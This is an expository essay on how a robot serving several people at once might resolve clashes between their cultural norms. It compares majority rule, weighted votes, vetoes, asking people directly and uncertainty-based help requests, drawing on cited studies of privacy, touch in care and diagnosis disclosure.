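The usual reply is to take turns or to share outcomes in proportion to each group's size. The three residents are a quarter of the people in the lounge, so the robot could play their music one day in four. Nine people would then get their music on three days out of four and three on the other, an average of 7.5 a day, compared with nine under majority rule. Many people would think that reduction fair if it avoids shutting out three of their neighbours.

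Turn-taking works for music because each side gains something from its own days, but it doesn't work for a norm that forbids something. A man who believes that nobody should film him at home would still object to a camera that films him only three days in four. Turn-taking also fails at an airport gate, because the people who lose today won't be back tomorrow for their turn.

There is a little evidence that a robot can favour whoever is losing out without annoying the others. In *Socio-cultural perception of robot backchannels*, Engwall and colleagues studied a robot that talked with a first-language speaker and a second-language speaker together. According to an editorial, *Socially, culturally and contextually aware robots*, the robot gave more and clearer signals of listening to whoever had spoken less. On a five-point scale where 3 meant balanced, the second-language speakers gave an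 average rating of 3.4, slightly in their own favour, and the first-language speakers gave 3.0, so the first-language speakers apparently did not feel neglected. But the experiment involved no vote and no clash of norms, and a nod to someone else is easier to accept than a day of their music.

### Strong objections and weak preferences

Majority rule counts a mild wish and a deep conviction equally. Suppose four people share a hospital room, and three would quite like the robot to keep its camera on so that it can find their glasses. The fourth has to undress for an examination and believes it is shameful for a machine to see her. Majority rule would keep the camera on, even though the three would hardly notice if it were off and she might remember being seen for years.

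The robot could instead weight each vote by how strongly the person feels. If her objection counts ten and each of the three others' wishes counts one, the robot turns the camera off, by ten votes to three. But the robot would have to find out how strongly people feel, and once people know that strong feelings count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate. The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that anyone could measure intensity reliably. You can learn which of two things a person prefers by offering her a choice, but no equally simple test shows how much more she wants it.

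One way round this is to give each person a fixed number of points to divide among many decisions. A resident who uses eight of her ten points on the camera then has only two left for the music. This might suit a household or a care home, but a traveller with only one question has no later decisions to save points for.

The operator could also set the weights in advance by kind of norm, so that norms about the body, for example, count for more than norms about tidiness. This is practical and would protect the woman in the hospital room. But the operator's ranking would then decide many cases regardless of how many people hold each norm, which makes this method closer to a site policy than to a vote.

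### Seven troubles with norms

The philosophers Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The Seven Troubles with Norm-Compliant Robots*, object to the assumption that a robot behaves well if it follows people's norms. They list seven problems:

1. **Norm biases.** Designers build in the norms of their own group without noticing. In the paper's example, a receptionist robot asks visitors to uncover their faces and offends some Muslim women. (Coggins and Steinert mention the hijab, which normally leaves the face visible, but the example works for a face veil.)
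2. **Paternalism.** A robot can hold people to standards they never chose, as when it ignores any command that contains a swear word.
3. **Tyranny of the majority.** A vote on the robot's norms can override or oppress the people who lose it.
4. **Pluralistic ignorance.** People may claim to support a norm that most of them privately dislike.
5. **Paths of least resistance.** People keep up habits that they no longer agree with. Staff who believe in equality may still suggest a male voice for a robot that gives orders.
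6. **Outdated norms.** Norms can change faster than robots do. Many Europeans gave up the handshake within weeks when COVID-19 arrived.
7. **Robot-induced norm change.** Robots may change the norms themselves. Some regular users of voice assistants have picked up a habit of speaking in commands.

The third and fourth are the most relevant to majority rule. The sixth is a particular problem for a robot that follows the majority in its training data, because that majority dates from when its makers collected the data.

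Coggins and Steinert argue that letting users vote on a robot's norms can lead to tyranny of the majority. Voting is the natural remedy if it is paternalistic for a few experts to choose the norms. But if 51% of users choose a norm and 49% reject it, the robot will behave badly in the eyes of almost half the people who helped to program it. They compare this to the Brexit referendum, in which 51.89% of voters decided the matter for everyone.

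An operator could require a much larger majority, such as 80%, but Coggins and Steinert argue that overwhelming support can protect what John Stuart Mill called "dead dogma", a belief that people hold because nobody questions it. One of their examples is the handshake, which spreads germs and obliges people who dislike contact to touch strangers. They also cite far worse norms, such as racial segregation in the United States and the exclusion of women from voting, which they think majorities would probably have voted to keep. A high threshold also means that sometimes no option will reach it, so somebody still has to choose a default for the robot.

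This argument combines two objections, that the minority loses and that the majority may be wrong. The first is specific to majority rule, but the second applies in much the same way to a robot that treats each person by their own norm, since one person's norm can be as bigoted as a crowd's. A common answer to both is to exclude some matters from any vote, as constitutions do with basic rights. A hospital could let patients vote on the robot's volume but not on whether it serves patients of every religion. Coggins and Steinert recommend involving marginalised people in the design of robots, which would at least let designers hear minority views before they decide anything.

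### When people hide what they think

Pluralistic ignorance can lead a robot to count a majority that doesn't exist. It occurs when people go along with a norm they privately dislike because they think everyone else supports it. Coggins and Steinert cite research by Prentice and Miller on American students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking but drank to fit in because they thought their dislike was unusual. O'Gorman found in the 1970s that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict segregation.

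Suppose a robot asks ten members of a family, in front of one another, whether it should always greet the eldest man first. Eight say yes, but five of them find the custom tiresome and agree only because they don't want to look disrespectful. The robot adopts the norm on a vote of eight to two, although only three of the ten support it.

A robot that learns by watching has the same difficulty, because it sees only what people do, and that can depend on who they are with. For *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction*, Fraune and colleagues (2019) placed a humanoid that gave directions in an Osaka shopping mall and coded video of 2,714 people, about 15% of whom interacted with it. People whose individual characteristics made them seem unlikely to approach the robot were more likely to do so if others in their group did. The study did not set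 out to test whether people hide their opinions, which is different from following a friend to a robot. But a robot that assumed each of these people had independently chosen to talk to it would overestimate the support for talking to robots.

Coggins and Steinert add that the robot can make things worse. Once it greets the eldest man first every day, the five doubters see another sign that everybody else approves. They may feel more alone in their families and be less likely to speak up.

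They suggest that researchers hold focus groups and ask people whether they truly endorse a norm or only follow it because others expect them to. That is the right question, but a focus group seems a poor place to ask it, since people hide these opinions from one another. They would probably answer more honestly in private, on a phone.

Even when people answer privately, the designer has to decide whether to count what they expect or what they would choose. The two counts can give opposite results, because everyone may expect a custom that few people like. Such a custom is still a norm, and if the robot ignores it, the grandfather will be offended and the rest of the family embarrassed, including those who voted against it in private.

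### Whether every head counts the same

Majority rule gives each person one vote, which conflicts with many norms of deference. Suppose a grandfather, his daughter and her three children share a living room with a robot. The children want it to play a noisy game with them, and both adults want it to be quiet. The children win by three to two. The grandfather may well mind the vote more than the noise, because in his view a child's wish doesn't count against a grandparent's.

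May's anonymity condition, which requires all votes to count equally, rules out the grandfather's view from the start. Someone who believes in equal votes sees this as fair, but the grandfather sees it as one culture's norm about families, which the robot has adopted without asking him. A vote on how to vote can't settle the matter either, because somebody must first decide whether the children take part in it.

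The disagreement disappears if the children share his norm. They want the game, but they may also believe that grandparents decide. A robot that counts preferences will then play the game, and one that counts norms will be quiet, by five votes to none. Majority rule can therefore support deference where most people accept it. The hard case is a family in which the children, or their mother, no longer do. (Votes about how somebody else should be treated raise a separate difficulty, since a family could outvote a grandmother about her own arm.)

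For *Adaptive Strategies for Multi-party Interactions with Robots in Public Spaces*, Mussakhojayeva, Kalidolda and Sandygulova (2017) asked people in a shopping mall whether a robot should adapt to children or to adults. They note that families often make a request together, so the robot has no single person to answer, but that when requests conflict, the robot has to make a value judgment. People's answers depended on how they were related to the child and whether they were parents themselves.

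Mussakhojayeva and Sandygulova (2019), in *Multi-party Interaction in Public Spaces*, added an online study, which found that people's attitudes to how a robot should adapt to a group in various public settings differed by culture. An online comparison can't show how families from different cultures who share a robot would react to how it treats the others. But it suggests that an airport can't get a neutral answer by polling its passengers about how much a child's wish should count, because the result would depend on how many of them were parents and where they came from.

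## Following the most restrictive norm

Under the most-restrictive rule, a robot does nothing that the norms of anyone present forbid, even if everyone else would allow it. If three of the four patients in a hospital room want the robot's camera on and the fourth objects, the robot turns it off. Under majority rule, the camera would stay on even while the fourth patient undressed.

Following the most restrictive norm means deliberately giving up May's condition of neutrality. Supporters of the rule think filming someone who objects is a worse mistake than not filming someone who wouldn't have minded.

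### Two unequal mistakes

The case for the rule is strongest for touch and disclosure, and it rests on five premises.

1. A robot wrongs a person if it touches her against her norms, or reveals something she expects it to keep private. She is not merely disappointed.
2. Nothing can undo the wrong. The robot can't take back the touch or make other people forget what they heard.
3. A robot that holds back usually does less harm, and it can put that harm right. A traveller who missed a handshake can have one a minute later, and a patient who didn't hear her results in front of visitors can hear them once the visitors leave.
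4. A robot among strangers often doesn't know what each of them would accept.
5. If it has to act without knowing, it should risk the mistake that it can repair.

It follows that the robot should hold back whenever an act would break somebody's norm, or has a fair chance of doing so.

Disputes about shared photos suggest that exposure is hard to undo. In *When Forcing Collaboration is the Most Sensible Choice*, Cherubini, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2021) write that these disputes may be impossible to resolve once somebody has posted the picture, particularly in severe cases. They cite a study of 1,033 people in which 30% of the disputes were never resolved.

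Suppose, for illustration, that an unwelcome handshake does ten units of harm and a missing one does one unit. If the chance that a stranger objects is p, offering a hand does 10p units of harm on average and holding back does 1 − p. The robot should hold back if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. But if withholding something more important does 20 units of harm, the robot should hold back only if p is more than two-thirds. The argument therefore supports a lot of caution about greetings and much less about care. Its weak point is the claim that a robot can put things right later, because a robot can make up for a mistake over a handshake but can't undo a broken hip.

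The argument also depends on the robot not knowing what each person wants. Once it knows that one patient forbids the camera and another needs it, it will learn nothing by waiting, and either choice will go against one of them. The argument is also about protecting the person whom the robot would touch or expose, so it doesn't explain why a bystander should be able to stop the robot from shaking someone else's hand.

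### The rule as an intersection

Let A be the set of actions the robot can take, and let Pᵢ be the actions in A that person i's norms permit. With n people present, the robot may choose only from P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ, the actions that every person's norms permit.

Suppose Ruth, Ines and Paul share a hospital bay. Ruth needs help to stand and is happy to take a robot's arm, but she thinks it's reckless for a machine to lift anyone it can't see. Ines is changing behind a half-drawn curtain and believes no machine may film her. Paul believes nobody should make a loud noise near sick people.

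| What the robot could do | Ruth | Ines | Paul | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift Ruth, camera on | Permits | Forbids | Permits | No |
| Lift Ruth, camera off | Forbids | Permits | Permits | No |
| Hold out its arm for Ruth to pull on, camera off | Permits | Permits | Permits | Yes |
| Call a nurse over the loudspeaker | Permits | Permits | Forbids | No |
| Wait | Permits | Permits | Permits | Yes |

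The intersection contains two acts, and the rule doesn't determine which one the robot should take. If the robot picks whichever helps Ruth more, it holds out its arm, and she gets up without offending anyone. The rule works well here because it rules out three acts that would each have broken somebody's norm and leaves one that solves the problem.

### Deny-overrides

Computer systems also have to combine rules from several sources. For example, a person may set some of the rules on disclosing their personal data, while the company that holds the data sets others. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a 2024 draft from the standards body OASIS, defines a language for writing such rules and several ways to combine them. Under "deny-overrides", the system denies a request if any rule returns "deny". Under "permit-overrides", it permits the request if any rule returns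 "permit". Under "first-applicable", it follows the first rule in the list that applies to the request.

If each person's norms are treated as one rule, deny-overrides amounts to following the most restrictive norm. A hospital might instead want permit-overrides when a patient is already falling, so that the robot can grab her if any one rule permits it. A family that wants the robot to defer to the grandfather could use first-applicable and list his rules first.

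A rule in this language can also return "not applicable" or "indeterminate", and a robot can get the same results with strangers, because it doesn't know their norms. Its designer has to decide how it should treat an unknown norm. If the robot treats it as permission, it will hug people who hate being hugged, but if it treats it as a refusal, it will hardly be able to do anything in an airport, where almost everyone is a stranger.

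A refusal by a computer generally does less harm than a refusal by a robot. An employee who is refused access to a file can ask again tomorrow, but a patient whom a robot refuses to lift may try to stand up alone. The language lets a rule attach an obligation to a decision, meaning something the system should do when it enforces that decision. This would help because a hospital could attach "call a nurse" to every refusal to lift.

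### Vetoes over photographs

A group photo creates a conflict much like the one over a camera in a ward, because one picture shows everyone in it. Researchers have tested vetoes on photos with users, but nobody seems to have tested vetoes with people who share a robot.

Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, asked 50 people to imagine that they were in ten photos each. Participants chose who should be able to see each photo, then learned that other people in it disagreed about one viewer and said whether they would give way. Such and Criado compared the 500 answers with the results of three rules. A veto matched the answers most often, followed by a majority vote and then letting the uploader decide. Many participants who wanted to share a photo were willing not to if sharing it might hurt someone else in it.

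Such and Criado found the veto "too restrictive to be suitable for all situations". People who would rather not share a photo of themselves in front of a monument often don't mind much if somebody else shares it, but under a veto their mild reluctance is enough to block it.

The method that matched participants best was Such and Criado's own, which estimates how willing each person is to give way. It uses the sensitivity of the photo to that person (S) and the importance to her of the disputed viewer (I), both on a scale up to 5:

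W = ½ × [(5 − I)/(5 + I) + (5 − S)/(5 + S)]

A score above 0.5 counts as willing, so someone with S = 2 and I = 1, who scores 0.55, is willing, while someone with S = 2 and I = 2, who scores 0.43, is not. If everyone is willing, the majority decides. If the unwilling people all want the same thing, they get it. The software refuses to share the photo only if the unwilling people disagree with one another.

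A robot could follow the same steps and use the veto only when people on both sides care a lot. The woman who is undressing would still get the camera turned off, because the others only want help finding their glasses. A guest who slightly dislikes cameras could no longer overrule a woman who is afraid to wait alone in the lobby. But the robot would have to judge how strongly people feel, which is as hard here as with weighted votes. The study's participants were also imagining themselves in photos among friends, and the study didn't vary culture.

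In a survey, Cherubini and colleagues showed 1,792 American adults storyboards of several ways to handle disputes over posting group photos. In one, everyone in the photo picks an audience, from "private" to "public", and the software applies the strictest choice. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, respondents gave it an average of 4.67 when they imagined posting the photo and 4.73 when they imagined being in it. They liked it about as much as software that blurs the face of anyone who hasn't agreed to appear. These ratings are mildly favourable, but respondents judged only a storyboard, so the results don't show how people would behave after the software had blocked a few of their own photos.

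Blurring one person restricts the others less than a veto does, because they can still share the picture. This makes a joint conflict partly separable. *Face/Off* (Maggi, 2015) describes a system for Facebook that lets people control who sees their own face in a photo. The system prevented users from identifying their contacts in 87.35% of the restricted photos. A robot could blur Ines in its video while it lifts Ruth. That would satisfy Ines if she minds only other people seeing the recording, but not if she minds a machine looking at her at all.

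### When doing nothing is wrong

In the table, Ruth's norm permits waiting, but many people believe that someone who can help a patient to stand must do so, and that walking away is neglect. Such norms oblige the robot to act, so it breaks them by doing nothing. A milder example is a robot that ignores an old man because somebody objects to each kind of greeting. Ignoring him is more insulting than a clumsy bow would have been.

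A designer can handle such norms in two ways, and neither works well. If she leaves them out and records only prohibitions on particular acts, waiting is always permitted. The robot then always has an option, but it may leave Ruth sitting on the edge of her bed for an hour. If she includes them, waiting is no longer in Ruth's set of permitted actions, and the intersection can be empty. Suppose Ruth's wrists are too weak to pull on the robot's arm. Ines forbids a lift with the camera on, Ruth forbids a lift with it off, Paul forbids the loudspeaker, and Ruth forbids waiting, so the robot has no permitted option.

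Most people would tell the robot to call the nurse, because disturbing Paul is the least serious of the four offences. This is good advice, but it requires weighing one person's norm against another's, and the rule was attractive partly because it avoided that. A hospital can prevent some of these conflicts by giving the robot more options. For example, all three people would accept a silent message to the nurse's phone.

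### Every newcomer can only say no

When another person arrives, the robot keeps only the options that the newcomer's norms also allow. Its set of options can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow until somebody leaves. Suppose each person has a one-in-ten chance of holding a norm against any given act, independently of everyone else. The chance that nobody's norms rule out the act is about 35% with ten people, 12% with twenty, and 0.5% with fifty. Members of a community share many norms, so real crowds would probably narrow the options more slowly. Even so, a rule that suits a two-bed room could leave a robot at a departure gate with almost no permitted acts.

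This rule also lets one person stop the robot dishonestly. A guest who finds it annoying can silence it by claiming that her culture forbids it to speak. Under majority rule, she would have only one vote, however much she exaggerated.

This rule protects minorities better than majority rule does, but only when they want to stop the robot from doing something. In the care home where three residents lose every vote to the other nine, the three could block anything that offends them. But they still couldn't hear their own music if even one neighbour thought music in the lounge improper.

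### Touch in care

The asymmetry argument looks most convincing for touch, but care is difficult without touch. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) cites observations of 165 encounters between nurses and patients. Nurses used instrumental touch, which is needed for a task such as dressing a wound, in 78% of the encounters. They used affective touch, such as a comforting hand on the arm, in 42%.

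Chen and colleagues tested how people react to both kinds of touch from a robot. Their 56 participants, mostly engineering students, lay one at a time in a hospital bed while a robot called Cody reached over and wiped their forearm with a towel. Nobody had told them it would touch them. The movement was the same for everyone, but the robot told half of them that it was cleaning their arm and the other half that everything would be all right. Within each half, some heard this before the touch and others afterwards.

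Ten of the 28 people in the comforting condition agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning condition (p = .004). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the cleaning touch 4.8 for necessity and the comforting touch 2.9. People who heard the robot speak before the touch preferred no touch more strongly than those who heard it afterwards. Chen and colleagues suspect that its voice startled them. The robot announced what it would do rather than asking permission, so the result doesn't show that asking would have the same effect.

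A robot that refuses all touch would therefore have spared ten people an unwelcome pat but failed to clean 27 people who had no objection. A better rule would depend on the purpose of the touch. However, the participants were healthy Americans aged 18 to 29, and the robot pressed on their arms with an average force of 2.4 newtons, about the weight of a cup of water. Helping somebody to stand takes much more force, and a patient who dislikes it can't safely tell the robot to let go halfway up. Chen and colleagues mention moving patients as a job for robots but did not test it.

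Comforting touch from a robot is sometimes welcome. In an experiment by Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer, 48 students at a European university talked with a humanoid robot, which patted some of them on the hand. According to PsyPost's *A pat on the hand from a humanoid robot boosts positive feelings* (2021), the pat improved people's mood and made them more likely to comply with the robot. The robots and settings differed, which may explain why the students liked a touch that many of Cody's participants didn't. The effect on compliance calls for caution, since a patient might agree to something because a robot had patted her hand. Responses may also depend on the individual. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues review, a virtual character touched people through a device that squeezed their hands. People who liked being touched by other people tended to feel closer to the character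 after the squeeze, while people who disliked it tended to feel less close.

In Ruth's case, these results weaken the premise that holding back does little harm. She needs instrumental touch, the kind that people in the Cody study mostly accepted, and without it she may fall or not reach the toilet in time. If she refuses the robot's touch, the asymmetry still gives it a good reason not to touch her and to fetch a nurse. If the only obstacle is somebody else's norm, the robot has to weigh possible injury against possible offense, which the most-restrictive rule doesn't allow.

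### What a robot should say when it declines

A robot that follows this rule will often refuse people, so how it refuses matters. It could give the norm as its reason, claim that it can't do what the person wants, or give no reason.

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) showed 97 Americans videos in which someone asks a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. For each of three requests, participants chose which of the robot's four refusals they preferred, which gave 291 choices.

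| Reason the robot gives | Choices |
| --- | --- |
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 |

Participants wanted to hear the norm in 89% of cases, whether the cup held coffee or was empty. They were split over whether the robot should add that it would probably fail. Some thought this weakened the moral point, and others wanted to know what the robot could do. Hanson and colleagues also warn that a robot that mentions only its weak arms implies that it would have complied if its arms were stronger.

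How politely the robot refuses also matters. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, showed 200 online participants a robot whose teammate asks it to do things such as tamper with a colleague's pay code or play a prank on her. The robot refuses bluntly, formally with an apology, in a chummy way, or by hinting. On seven-point scales, participants rated the formal refusal most appropriate (6.14), followed by the blunt one (5.76), the chummy one (5.24) and the hint (5.14). They also rated the blunt and formal refusals more likely to work (5.17 and 5.13) than the chummy one (4.63) or the hint (4.05). One participant complained that she couldn't tell whether a hint meant yes or no.

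A robot that declines to lift Ruth should therefore be direct and formal, and it should give its real reason. But in both experiments the robot was refusing an improper request, and Ruth has done nothing improper. If the robot told her that lifting her would be wrong, it would be scolding a sick woman for wanting to get up. It also shouldn't explain that Ines objects to the camera, because that would reveal something about Ines to the whole bay. It could say, "I'm sorry, I keep my camera off in this room, and I don't lift people without it. I've sent for a nurse." With this answer, the robot tells the truth, blames nobody, and lets Ruth know what will happen next. She may still guess whose privacy the robot is protecting, because the room has only three beds.

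The wording might not suit every listener. In the study by Mott and colleagues, 188 of the 200 participants were North American, and the researchers note that politeness strategies vary across cultures. A patient from a community where people soften a refusal or leave it unspoken might find a plain "I don't" rude, even when the robot says it to respect someone else's norm.

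## Asking the people present

A robot that won't lift Ruth because Ines is changing could start by asking Ines whether she minds. Ines might say she has finished, or ask it to wait while she pulls the curtain shut. A considerate stranger would usually ask first.

People are usually the best authority on their own norms, so a robot that asks doesn't have to guess them from a face, an accent or a national average. It would ask a woman from Leicester the same question as her white colleague, instead of greeting her as a foreigner. Asking can also satisfy norms that a correct guess would break, since someone who would gladly take a robot's arm may still object if it takes hers without permission.

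Asking may even resolve a conflict. The robot may learn that nobody minds, or someone may suggest an option that wasn't on its list, such as closing the curtain. People may also give way once they know what matters to somebody else, as many participants did in Such and Criado's study of shared photographs.

### When a robot should ask

A robot that asked about everything would exhaust people, so its designers need a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed one, and later researchers have often built on it. The paper's system, KnowNo, handles errands such as putting "the bowl" in a microwave when two bowls are on the counter. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. A robot could use the same steps to choose a greeting.

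1. The designer picks an acceptable error rate, ε.
2. A language model writes four things the robot could do next, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
3. Before the robot starts work, its makers collect N example situations and label each with the right answer. They score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad guess.
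4. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

The shortlist then contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, however poor the model's probabilities are. This holds only if new situations come from the same source as the examples.

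Suppose a hotel collects 400 examples in which guests say which greeting suited them, and accepts an error rate of 15%. Then q is the 341st lowest score. If that score is 0.78, the robot keeps every greeting whose probability is at least 0.22. For an error rate of 5%, q is the 381st lowest score. If that score is 0.88, the threshold drops to 0.12.

| | First guest | Second guest |
| --- | --- | --- |
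| Bow | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Handshake | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Wave | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Words only | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Something else | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **At a 15% error rate** | Robot bows | Robot asks: bow or handshake? |
| **At a 5% error rate** | Robot asks: bow or handshake? | Robot asks: bow, handshake or wave? |

(Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter than this, in case the makers happen to collect an unlucky set of examples.)

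A robot has to ask a lot of questions to keep its error rate low. In one test, Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask for help, but it asked at least once in 92% of the 50 trials. In an office kitchen, it asked in 67% of trials. When they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target but asked 86% of the time. A robot that guesses badly about people must therefore question most of them to keep its error rate down.

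The error rate is also an average over everybody the robot meets, so the method doesn't prevent a robot from failing the same minority every day. Suppose nine-tenths of a hotel's guests come from one community, and the robot greets them correctly 95% of the time. It could greet all the other guests incorrectly and still be right 85.5% of the time overall, which meets the hotel's target.

Joint conflicts are a more basic difficulty. With KnowNo, a robot asks a person for help when it is unsure which action is right, and the method relies on that person answering faithfully. If the robot already knows that the two guests in the hotel lobby disagree about the camera, it has no uncertainty to resolve, and asking them would only produce two faithful but contradictory answers.

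### Putting a price on questions

Later systems try to ask fewer or better questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for conformal prediction, which gave shorter shortlists and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish a robot that doesn't know what somebody wants from one that can't do it. If several options remain on the shortlist, their robot asks the person what she meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a human to step in and correct its movements. This robot wouldn't ask Ruth how she would like a lift that it can't perform.

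Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, notes that the conformal guarantee doesn't carry over to a new domain, so examples from a hotel provide no guarantee in a hospital. His own system assigns a penalty to each mistake instead of fixing an error rate. It estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes it, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected penalty.

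Derner assigns a penalty of 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the average penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so the robot acts only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the instruction might instead be unsafe, the penalty for wrongly acting is 20, and the robot needs to be about 95% sure the instruction is clear before it acts. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists might talk the robot into carrying it out.

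Derner fitted the system to household instructions and then tested it unchanged in two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. Its decisions had significantly lower penalties than those of simpler methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 comparisons in the new settings. The tests used written instructions and small language models, and did not involve people with different norms.

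Penalties suit cultural norms better than a single error rate does, because an operator can set a higher penalty for questions where people dislike them. If the penalty for a needless question were 3, the robot would act once it was 62.5% sure. But two guests at the same desk may differ greatly in how much they mind a question, and the robot would need to know their norms to set the right penalty for each.

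### What a mediating robot can do

*Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, a 2024 workshop paper by Civit, Stower and colleagues, lists nine ways a robot could respond when two people want different things from it.

| What the robot does | Whether it asks |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, or it waits for the users to agree | No |
| Picks one preference at random | No |
| Follows the expert's preference, if there is an expert | No |
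| Chooses an intermediate or alternative option | No |
| Weighs the preferences and follows the most significant | No |
| Weighs the preferences and alternates in proportion | No |
| Runs an algorithm that optimises for several aims at once | No |
| Discusses the matter with one user to refine her preferences | Yes, but only her |
| Discusses the matter with all users to reach an agreement | Yes |

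Only the last two count as asking. A robot might have to question people before it could weigh their preferences, but questioning them doesn't let them decide. A guest who tells the robot she dislikes cameras hasn't agreed to whatever weight it later gives her dislike. Software that weighs several users' arguments, as in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), doesn't let them decide either, because an algorithm decides which arguments win. A discussion with one user is enough only if nobody else is affected. If the robot waits, people may settle the matter themselves, but someone who doesn't know there is a choice can't take part.

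Civit and colleagues also list four levels of explanation. The robot can act without explaining, give a reason that doesn't mention other users, say that another user wants something different, or give that user's reason. At every level the robot has already decided, so it isn't asking. The levels still affect how a robot asks, since it can hardly invite people to settle a conflict without revealing that there is one.

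In the paper's example, a nutritionist has told a home robot that its user should eat less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. The robot could offer water and say that he should cut down on sugar, or it could add that his nutritionist wants him to, which he probably already knows. In Ruth's hospital bay, however, the robot would tell her at the third level that somebody objects to the camera, and at the fourth that Ines is undressing.

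Civit and colleagues suggest that the robot could then tell the nutritionist that the user took the water but didn't seem happy, so that she might allow him a few sodas a week. A robot that relays information like this could find compromises between people who never meet, though some people don't want a robot to report their mood. Civit and colleagues did not test these actions or determine how they would affect trust in the robot or relations between the users.

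### Who should hear a diagnosis

Doctors face a well-studied version of this problem when a family wants them to withhold a serious diagnosis from a patient. The patient may agree with her family or may want to know.

For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient whose cancer has spread and can't be cured, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide about machines that would prolong the patient's life for a little while.

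| Respondents | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) wanted the family to decide about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family the truth, but people disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

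The differences between the groups are large, but they are a poor guide to an individual's views. If doctors told all 800 people their diagnosis, they would go against what 28% of them thought right for the patient in the story. If doctors instead followed the majority view in each ethnic group, they would withhold the diagnosis only from Korean Americans and still go against the views of 27%. Following each group's majority helps more with the prognosis, reducing the figure from 46% to 38%.

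Opinion also varied within the groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers wanted the doctor to reveal the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the others. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those aged 81 or over wanted this, compared with 52% of younger people. Doctors' norms have changed too. Blackhall and colleagues cite surveys showing that in 1961, 90% of American physicians did not tell patients they had cancer, while by 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) surveyed 180 physicians in the Chinese province of Shandong for *To Tell or Not* and found that doctors still often concealed such diagnoses.

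Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and take part in decisions, or would rather leave both to their families. They argue that a doctor who insists on telling a patient everything, when that goes against the patient's deepest values, is practising another form of "doctor knows best". In their view, a patient who leaves these matters to her son is exercising her autonomy.

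*Cultural Differences in Patients' Preferences for Paternalism* describes a case in which asking could have helped. Mrs Y, a 60-year-old Japanese American, came to an emergency room with a fever and bruises. Her family learned that she had leukaemia and claimed the right to keep it from her, but the doctors told her because they thought she should make her own decisions. Both sides acted on a norm about how someone else should be treated. A doctor who follows Blackhall and colleagues would ask Mrs Y how much she wanted to know and who else should be told.

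Asking her isn't completely neutral, because a family that wants to spare her the whole subject may object to the question. But it imposes less than telling her outright, since she can reply that the doctor should talk to her son.

The survey asked what a doctor should do for an imaginary patient, and respondents might want something different for themselves. It also asked about doctors rather than robots, and few hospitals would let a robot deliver a cancer diagnosis. But a robot can reveal one by accident. If it tells the woman in the opening scene that her oncology appointment is at three, she learns what her son may have been trying to keep from her. If the hospital has already asked her whether she wants to know her diagnosis, it could put her answer in the robot's instructions.

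### What a question gives away

The timing of a question matters because it can reveal what the asker knows. A doctor who asks every new patient how much she would like to know gives nothing away, but if he asks only one patient, after her biopsy, she can guess why. A robot could make the same mistake by asking, "Would you like your son to leave before I give you this message?" Parent and son would then both know that the message is sensitive.

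It is safer to ask everybody the same question at the same point, whether or not there is a conflict. A hospital could do this at admission and a hotel at booking. But Stanford Geriatrics' *Delivery of Care* notes that some Koreans believe talking about illness and death can make them happen. In *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness*, a study of 26 older Korean Americans in New York, 15 thought it best to avoid talking about serious illness and dying before they occur. Some patients may therefore least want to hear the question at admission, even though asking it then reveals least. A form can soften the question by asking whom the staff should speak to about the patient's care, without mentioning death.

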